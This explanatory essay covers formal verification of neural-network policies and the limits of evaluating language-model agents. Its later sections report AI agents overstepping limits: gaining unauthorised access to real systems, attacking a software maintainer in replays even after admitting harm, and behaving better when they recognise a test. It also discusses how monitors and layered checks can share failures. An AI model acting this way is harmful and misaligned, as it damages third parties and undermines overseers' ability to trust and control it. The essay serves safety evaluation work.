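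Short proofs lose accuracy largely because they treat related quantities separately. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 10 and 0 to the right answer for some inputs, and 0 and 10 for the others. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving what the two parts have in common into one of them, which accounts for the difference between the last two rows of the table.

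At a given proof length, guarantees tended to be better for networks that more closely matched the description of the mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to test explanations from any source, because the quality of the guarantee reflects the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof reflects its simplicity.

The 95.3% guarantee concerns how often the network is right. It holds with certainty, whereas random testing could give a tighter figure but only at a stated confidence level. The guarantee doesn't identify the inputs on which the network may be wrong, and a claim that the network is never wrong would require a guarantee of 100%.

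Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used a surrogate and bounded its difference from the network. Their networks had to work out the result of shuffling five objects twice, which gives 14,400 possible pairs of shuffles. The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly.
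2. Calculate the margin by which it prefers the right answer to any other.
3. Calculate how far the real network's preferences could differ from the idealised one's.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and the real network's margin can differ from that by at most 3, the real network must be right too. The idealised network treats all pairs of shuffles alike, so a single run is enough to find its margin. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for checking every input.

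The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the networks without a guarantee and found that many did not work the way their explanation proposed. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

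*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a part of the transformer that earlier work had treated as a black box. The networks in the study add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. In this part of the network, each neuron in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the area under the whole curve. The error of such an approximation has a known mathematical bound, so Yip and colleagues could bound this part's error without running it on every pair of numbers.

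All of these networks process each input separately. A proof about a policy's runs would also have to account for how each action affects the next state. The tasks are tiny, and people had to work out each mechanism by hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate the process with a crosscoder, a second network that breaks down the activity in all of a model's layers into a shared set of features. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

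error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and more than 100 after ten. Gross and colleagues had encountered a similar problem. Their bound was calculated for the worst possible combination of small approximation errors, so it was far larger than the actual error.

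*Interactions between crosscoder features* tested the method on small language models, including one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds are informative within a single layer of the type Yip and colleagues studied, but still too loose to guarantee anything about a full model.

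## What does it take to certify a policy today?

A verifier can try to certify a policy once it has the network, a written property and the states in which the property should hold. The survey by Marzari and colleagues sorts verifiers by what they check. Step-wise methods check one decision, multi-step methods check whole runs, and enumeration methods map all the inputs that lead to a given output. Checking one decision can take seconds for a small network with a few inputs. Checking whole runs is much harder because the analysis must also include the policy's environment.

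### Searching for a forbidden action

In the survey's example, a laser-guided robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The verifier receives the network, the box of laser readings and the forbidden result, which is that "forward" scores at least as high as both "left" and "right". It searches the box for a reading that produces this result. Unless it runs out of time, it returns either such a reading as a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

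A verifier can cover infinitely many readings because neural networks consist of simple parts. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and, in a common design called ReLU, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a fixed choice of which neurons have positive totals, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of positive and non-positive totals.

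*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, and so hard in the worst case. Its solver saves time by considering both cases for a neuron only when it has to. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The solver still proved several properties, including that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

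### Bounding every output at once

Another approach is to calculate limits on the network's output for the whole box. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy network that steers an aircraft away from an intruder. The inputs are the intruder's distance x, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y and another computes x + y. The steering angle is the first minus the second, and it must not exceed 20.

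1. The first neuron is lowest at 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11 and highest at 2 × 6 + 3 × 5 = 27.
2. The second is between 4 + 1 = 5 and 6 + 5 = 11.
3. The steering angle is therefore between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22.

The upper limit is above 20, so this doesn't show whether the angle can exceed 20. The angle can never be 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only when x and y are at their highest, and the second falls to 5 only when they are at their lowest.

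The verifier can get tighter bounds by splitting the box in two. If y is between 1 and 3, the same calculation gives a steering angle between 2 and 16. If y is between 3 and 5, it gives an angle between 6 and 20. The angle doesn't exceed 20 in either half, so the property holds for the whole box. Splitting on x instead gives upper limits of 20 and 21, so the verifier would have to keep splitting.

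It can also avoid the problem by keeping the formulas and subtracting them, which gives x + 2y. This is between 6 and 16, so the verifier doesn't need to split. The subtraction is valid here because both neurons are always positive. When a neuron's total could be positive or negative, many verifiers enclose its output between straight lines. Suppose the total is between −2 and 2. The upper line rises from an output of 0 when the total is −2 to an output of 2 when the total is 2. At a total of 0, it therefore allows an output of 1, although the true output is 0. Errors like this build up from layer to layer until the limits are too loose and the verifier has to split again.

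ReluVal, the program that Wang, Pei and colleagues built on these ideas, was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. Within four hours, it proved a property that Reluplex had not settled after five days. α,β-CROWN, a more recent verifier that bounds and splits, won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

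The competition also shows how a proof can be wrong about the network in use. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample to see whether it violates the property, because they generally don't know the right answers in advance. A claimed proof has no such quick test, so a bug in a verifier can produce a false certificate that goes unnoticed. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues warn that whether an input very close to a property's boundary violates the property can depend on how the software carries out the calculation. A reliable certificate therefore needs either a safety margin or a verifier that accounts for rounding.

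### Safe steps and unsafe runs

Even a flawless proof about each decision may not make a run safe. Suppose a car must stay within 100 centimetres of its lane's centre, and a verifier has proved that sensor noise can never shift it more than 2 centimetres per step from where the policy would otherwise have steered it. This is true of two policies. One holds its course, and the other also corrects a tenth of its distance from the centre at each step. If x is that distance and e is the error, the next position is

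x + e for the policy that holds its course

0.9x + e for the policy that corrects

If the errors all point the same way, the first car reaches the edge of the lane after 50 steps and leaves it on the next. If the second car starts within 20 centimetres of the centre, it stays within 20 centimetres, because even from that distance the worst next position is 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20. A step-wise check of the noise can't distinguish these policies.

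Reachability analysis can certify a policy. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the actions the policy could take in them, uses a model of the car to bound the states that could follow, and repeats. If the correcting car starts at the exact centre, it is within 2 centimetres of it after one step, 3.8 after two and 5.42 after three. Kaulen and colleagues call this closed-loop verification, while the open-loop checks in their competition cover only the network's output.

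Looseness in the bounds compounds in a closed loop because the verifier calculates each set from the previous one. Suppose it makes every set 15% too wide. For the correcting car, the calculated distance then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035 per step, plus the new errors. After 27 steps the set includes positions outside the lane, so the verifier can't prove that the car stays inside, although it always does.

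The survey by Marzari and colleagues finds no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification of learned policies. Control engineering researchers do share a set of benchmarks for neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested four tools on 12 such problems.

### Properties that depend on the order of events

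A collision is easy to specify because it is a single bad state. Other requirements concern what happens over time, and engineers write these in temporal logic. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, O₁ and O₂, never enter the conference room C while it is busy, and visit the break room B at least once:

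□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

A verifier can translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress, such as which office the robot still has to visit. The verifier then checks the combinations of building and automaton states. With 1,000 building states and a three-state automaton, there are up to 3,000 combinations. For complicated requirements and large environments, the number can grow exponentially.

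A recorded run can refute some parts of this formula but not others. A single visit to the busy conference room refutes the third part. No finite recording can refute the last part, because the robot might still visit the break room later. An extension called signal temporal logic allows deadlines. If the robot must reach the break room within ten minutes, a ten-minute recording without a visit is a counterexample.

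### Barrier functions and shields

A barrier function can prove that a run of any length is safe without calculating where the policy might be at each step. It assigns a number h(s) to every state and meets three conditions:

1. h(s) ≥ 0 in every permitted starting state.
2. h(s) < 0 in every unsafe state.
3. If h(s) ≥ 0 and the policy acts, h is still at least 0 in the next state.

A run then starts with h at 0 or above and keeps it there, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. For the correcting car, h = 20 − |x| works if the car starts within 20 centimetres of the centre.

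Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and can only brake. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is the strongest possible braking, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2b)

The second term is the stopping distance. At 10 metres per second with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop. At 12 metres from the obstacle, h is 2. At 8 metres, h is −2, and the car hasn't hit the obstacle yet but can no longer avoid it.

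The same formula can act as a runtime shield, a program that checks each action before the car carries it out. If an action would make h negative, the shield brakes as hard as possible instead. Full braking keeps h constant, so a safe action is always available while h is at least 0. The guarantee then holds whatever the network outputs, but only if the car can brake as hard as the formula assumes. On ice that limits braking to 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a shield designed for a stopping distance of 10 metres would brake far too late. The shield in Shefin and colleagues' xSRL also replaces risky actions, but it doesn't give this kind of guarantee because it relies on a learned estimate of risk.

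A Lyapunov function can be used to show that a system settles down. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Without noise, the correcting car's distance from the centre is a Lyapunov function, because it shrinks by a tenth with each step. A car that starts 100 centimetres from the centre is within 10 centimetres of it after 22 steps.

For many systems, nobody knows a suitable formula. Researchers then train a second network to act as the barrier or Lyapunov function, and a verifier has to prove that this network meets the conditions in every relevant state. Marzari and colleagues conclude in their survey that these methods still require verification, but shift it to the second network. They also note that shielding of this kind has been demonstrated mainly in small environments with discrete states.

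### Mapping all the failures

A single counterexample doesn't show whether the policy fails in a tiny corner of the box or in half of it. Enumeration is the search for every input in the box that leads to the unwanted output. The result also serves as an explanation because it shows where the policy fails.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes an exact method that uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input in a box violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. The whole box is safe if no input violates the property, and unsafe if none satisfies it. Otherwise the method cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each part. For a toy network with two inputs and a grid of 10,201 points, it found 8,951 violations, a rate of 87.7%.

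Counting violations is #P-complete, and computer scientists expect it to be even harder than finding one. On networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took three to four hours with two inputs and was unfinished after 24 hours with five.

The same paper therefore introduces CountingProVe, which estimates the violation rate with a stated confidence. One test used the property that ACAS Xu should never give "clear of conflict" the worst score of its options when an intruder is distant and slow. Of the 45 networks, 34 violate this property. For one of them, CountingProVe took four hours to bound the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence. This rate is the share of possible inputs, not of flights, so it doesn't establish how often the system fails in use.

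Other methods describe the region with a limited number of simple shapes. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly splits the input box and uses bound propagation to find shapes that provably lie inside the region. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces RF-ProVe, which gives up some certainty for speed. RF-ProVe trains many small decision trees on sampled inputs, turns their branches into candidate boxes, and keeps a box only if about 1,380 samples from it all produce the output in question. By the formula for clean runs, this gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of that box belongs to the region.

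They compared the methods on VCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, and on three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and flying an aircraft into formation.

| Task and network | Method | Share of region found | Number of shapes | Wrongly included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS, 21 hidden neurons | Exact | 100% | 131 | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
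| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 15 | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 15 | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |
| Pole balancing, 128 neurons | PREMAP | 75.5% | 66 | 0% | 32 seconds |
| Pole balancing | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 22 | 0.3% | 4.5 seconds |
| Moon landing, 128 neurons | PREMAP | 75.1% | 97 | 0% | 85 seconds |
| Moon landing | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 42 | 0.3% | 59 seconds |
| Formation flying, 512 neurons | PREMAP | 78.7% | 1,002 | 0% | 656 seconds |
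| Formation flying | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 136 | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

The exact method took nearly two hours on VCAS, which has only four inputs, and it can't handle the larger networks. PREMAP was about 500 times faster on VCAS because it left about 9% of the region unmapped.

The regions in these tests are those where the network picks a particular output, although the survey by Marzari and colleagues presents the figures as coverage of unsafe regions. For VCAS the output is "clear of conflict", which is often the right advice. The results show how quickly the methods can map a region, and would apply to an unsafe region of similar shape.

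Certifying that the rest of the box is safe takes an outer bound, a shape that contains the entire unsafe region, so that everything outside it is safe. Finding 90% of the region from the inside isn't enough, because the missing 10% could be anywhere in the rest of the box. PREMAP can calculate outer bounds too. For VCAS, Zhang and colleagues typically needed a single shape, only about 4% larger than the region, and about one second. An outer bound, which can support a claim that something never happens, can therefore also take less computation than an inner one.

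RF-ProVe's boxes can't support such a claim, even inside a box, because the policy may behave differently in up to 0.5% of the box's volume. Other probabilistic verifiers have the same limit. They bound the probability of an unsafe action when the input is uncertain, or the probability that a run breaks a temporal rule, so they can only support a claim that failures are rare under the assumed conditions.

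### What remains out of reach

Many of these proofs concern networks with fewer inputs than even a tiny image has pixels. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that splitting inputs becomes drastically less efficient as their number grows. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of each of 100 pixels gives about 10³⁰. Verifiers can avoid some of this by splitting on neurons instead, but the number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of neurons split.

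Specifying the property is also difficult. A range of laser readings can describe an obstacle ahead, but nobody can write a list of pixel ranges that covers every image of a child in the road and nothing else. For image networks, researchers usually verify that small changes to a particular picture don't change the network's answer. A thousand such proofs would cover only small variations of a thousand pictures, and a new street scene would probably not be among them.

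For claims about runs, most methods also assume that the model of the environment is known or accurate. Allowing for worn tyres or unpredictable drivers makes the model more realistic, but makes the reachable sets larger and the property harder to prove.

**Policies with memory.** A recurrent policy carries an internal state from one step to the next, so the same camera image can lead to different actions depending on what came before. Verifying its response to an image requires knowing which internal states a real history could produce. The usual methods bound these states too loosely, so they can report spurious counterexamples. An exact description of the unsafe internal states is at least as hard to compute as the counts that verifiers already fail to complete on small networks without memory.

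**Transformers.** Transformer policies take a history of varying length as input and use a mechanism called attention to weight its parts. Unlike ReLU, attention isn't made of straight-line pieces, so many exact methods don't apply. α,β-CROWN can calculate bounds for transformers, but the survey by Marzari and colleagues describes verifying transformer policies as an open problem, partly because existing methods don't capture how a decision depends on the history.

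**Several agents.** The number of joint situations to check grows exponentially with the number of agents. Checking each agent separately takes less computation, but it can miss failures caused by their interactions. For example, two cars might each have a proof that they swerve into an empty gap to avoid an obstacle. If both swerve into the same gap, they can collide even though both proofs are correct. Researchers don't yet know when separate checks are enough to guarantee the safety of a team.

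### How explanations can help a verifier

An explanation that is weak evidence by itself can still be useful to a verifier. A wrong suggestion may waste time, but it can't make a sound verifier prove something false.

The most direct use of summaries and local explanations is to suggest properties to verify. After watching a policy summary, a viewer may believe that a car always brakes for obstacles. If they write this down with a range of distances and speeds, a verifier can test it in states that the clips never showed. A local explanation with a region and a rule is almost ready to verify, since the region gives the set of inputs and the rule gives the required output.

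Zhang and colleagues test a rule of this kind on the pole-balancing network. Under the rule, the network should push left when the cart is right of centre and moving right, and the pole leans slightly right but is swinging left. PREMAP took 12.1 seconds to establish that the network does so in at least 90% of the region containing these states. In the terms used for local explanations, the rule's error is at most 10% if every state in the region counts equally. Showing that the network always pushes left there would still require checking the remaining states.

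Properties suggested by clips can leave out the same situations the clips leave out. A proof that the CoinRun agent always reaches a coin placed at the end of a level could be correct and still not reveal that the agent has learned the wrong goal.

Measures of influence can show which input a verifier should split. In the toy steering network, y can change the output by 2 × 4 = 8 and x by only 1 × 2 = 2, and splitting y completed the proof. ReluVal chooses the input automatically using gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each input. When Zhang and colleagues improved PREMAP's rule for choosing which input to split, its average computing time on the three control tasks fell by 51% for regions mapped from the inside.

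Explanations can also make a verifier's results easier to understand. On one pole-balancing problem, α,β-CROWN found that the property was false, while PREMAP used just two shapes to describe 94.9% of the states in which the network behaved correctly. A developer could use that description to see where the policy is dependable and where to collect more training data.

Such a map is easier to read when it has fewer shapes. For formation flying, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the region with 136 boxes, while an earlier probabilistic method covered 85% with 4,929. Each box is a rule that sets a lower and upper limit for each input, which people can read if the inputs are speeds and distances but not if they are pixels. Even 136 rules are a lot to read, and the evaluation did not test whether people understood them.

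A step-wise verifier returns a counterexample as a list of input values, but doesn't establish whether the policy ever reaches that state. A developer can start a simulator from the state to see what follows, then search recorded runs for similar states and watch clips of the moments before them. If the unsafe action leads to a crash and a recorded run contains a similar state, the failure deserves urgent attention. The policy may still reach the state even if no recorded run comes close to it, and ruling that out requires a multi-step proof.

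## Do the same limits apply to language-model agents?

The same limits apply to language-model agents, and more severely. A language-model agent works on a task by writing a command, reading the result and writing the next command, sometimes for hours. Companies now train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding code that passes its tests. The agent's network is therefore a policy. Its state is the text so far, including the instructions, the agent's earlier output and the results of its commands. Its action is the next token, a word or part of a word, and the network gives a probability for every possible token.

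A language-model agent with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible histories of just 1,000 tokens, compared with 10³⁰ images for the toy camera. As with camera images of a child in the road, nobody can write down the set of dangerous histories. Verifiers can't yet handle transformer policies of this kind, so developers have to rely on tests, records of use and explanations of individual decisions.

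The text may also omit the most important fact. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet, so a command that would have been harmless in the simulation could do real damage.

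### Where the cases come from

Evaluators often write the test situations themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed cases of sabotage. However, two of the models often refused to do some of the work, and a refusal doesn't show how the agent would have done it. The runs without sabotage are also evidence only about scenarios like the ones AISI wrote.

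Searching existing records is another way to find cases. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found that set, and the fourth incident in it, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. A first filter looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

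The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, but only about 2% of the transcripts got past the filter. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but even if those four were a random sample of all serious incidents, the search could still miss up to 53% of them, at 95% confidence. The four were probably easier to find than a random sample, since Anthropic already knew about them and they all came from tests built by the same partner.

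The search also covered only some of the settings where Claude models are used. In July 2026, the Claude model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against a real software maintainer during an AISI test. Anthropic's assessment of the four incidents doesn't cover this incident.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines several kinds of evidence into one argument about the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems will misuse that access in ways that lead to catastrophic harm. Anthropic judged that this risk was low as of July. The evidence included experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an assessment of the models' behaviour in tests, and monitoring of their work inside the company.

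The report calls undiscovered severe misalignment that shows up across most situations "very unlikely". For undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The claims differ because random tests soon reveal a flaw that affects one task in ten but will probably miss one that affects one in a million.

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better, even a huge number of clean tests may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. The CoinRun agent had a similar problem, because every training level shared a feature that later levels might lack. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the behaviour tests, partly because evaluation awareness might have weakened them. Anthropic's August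 report also lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well.

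That is a reasonable basis for a claim about harm, but it is weak evidence about the policy's choices. A car limited to walking pace is unlikely to kill anyone even if nobody knows how it steers. The claim also loses its support when the limit rises, and for these models it is rising quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

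Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, so the absence of alarming findings is weak evidence that the risk is low. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, for much the same reason as a viewer who sees only selected clips.

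### What an agent answers and what it does

When an evaluator asks an agent directly about an action, the answer may be easy to follow but a poor guide to behaviour. AISI's work on the July incident shows why. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the study, and the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

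During long tasks, a program periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 acted against the maintainer. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. From each edited summary they did two things:

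1. They let the agent continue the task for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet.
2. They asked the agent direct questions about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

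In reinforcement learning terms, the question and the unfinished task are different states, so the policy can act differently in them. The answers were correct as statements about harm, but they didn't show that the agent would stop. Someone who used them to predict its behaviour after 16 edits would have been wrong nearly every time.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even when their answers acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though the researchers think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. The gap between answers and actions also depended on the wording of the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

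One possible explanation is that a direct question raises an issue that the agent otherwise doesn't consider. In runs with an attack, the agent's written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that training meant to make a model behave well may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They would need details of the training to test this.

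These results show that an agent can recognise an action as harmful when asked about it and still take that action. The figures don't estimate how often agents attack people in ordinary use, because the researchers started from an incident chosen for its seriousness, varied the text around it and switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If answers and written reasoning can mislead, evaluators could look inside the network instead. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these work together. Such an explanation might eventually support proofs, as it did for the tiny networks that pick the largest of four numbers.

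Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of how a model works has proved difficult, while the need for partial accounts has grown. Investigators want to know what led a model to misbehave, and its written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

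Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have progressed faster. One such tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each internal number changes slightly, so it is a local explanation of one point in one text. The lens averages these tables over many points and applies the same average to every point it reads.

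That average can hide or distort what happens in individual cases. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some moments add enough noise to corrupt it. Their improved version sorts the internal activity into clusters, fits a separate table to each, largely discards the clusters that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

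A test of this kind shows that the tool can find a concept that researchers know should be there. It doesn't show that a concept is absent when the tool finds nothing, and a claim about safety usually requires evidence of absence. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

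### Can several kinds of partial evidence add up?

Developers usually make a bounded safety claim about certain models, a certain period and a certain kind of harm. Few people ask for proof that an agent will never do harm. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. A developer can defend such a claim with a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context.

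The argument for combining evidence is that a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, organises its findings under means, motive and opportunity. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has the means to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it had them, and a 10% chance that it would succeed if it tried. The overall chance is then one in 1,000, although no single piece of evidence is strong.

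The second and third figures must apply to an agent that meets the earlier conditions. An agent capable of causing a catastrophe is probably also better than most at avoiding detection. If its attempts would succeed half the time, the overall chance is one in 200.

Similar reasoning applies to checks for bad behaviour. Suppose behaviour tests, a monitor that reads the agent's text and a monitor that reads its internal activity each miss 20% of dangerous flaws. If their misses are independent, all three together miss only 0.8% of these flaws (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

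If 10% of flaws escape every check for a common reason, and each check independently misses 11.1% of the rest, each check still misses 20% overall. But all three miss about 10.1% of flaws, nearly thirteen times as many as if their misses were fully independent. Measuring each check separately would not reveal the difference.

Checks are therefore independent only if they don't fail for the same reasons. A behaviour test and a monitor that reads written reasoning can both fail if an agent recognises the test and doesn't write down its reasons. Using the same model to do the work and to check it creates another shared weakness. For example, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts in Anthropic's large search, and the August risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

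Testing and monitoring also both rely on the first claim in that report, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model could undermine oversight without leaving evidence, clean test results and monitoring records would both lose much of their value.

A second review of the same evidence doesn't provide independent evidence either. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR had much better access for its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it.

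Independent evidence may be easier to get about what agents can do, because it can come from many organisations. METR's June 2026 progress report combines open-ended challenge tasks, public information about how AI performs in practice, and "noteworthy absences of evidence". If agents could easily do something valuable, someone would probably have done it in public, so the lack of public examples suggests that they can't. That inference is weaker for abilities that people would keep secret or that an agent shows only in rare situations.

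Planted flaws can measure how well a search finds failures of the same kind, and they can also help test whether several checks are independent. If three independent checks each miss 200 of 1,000 planted flaws, about eight flaws should get past all three. If about 100 do, the checks share a weakness, and multiplying their error rates would make the agent look far safer than it is.
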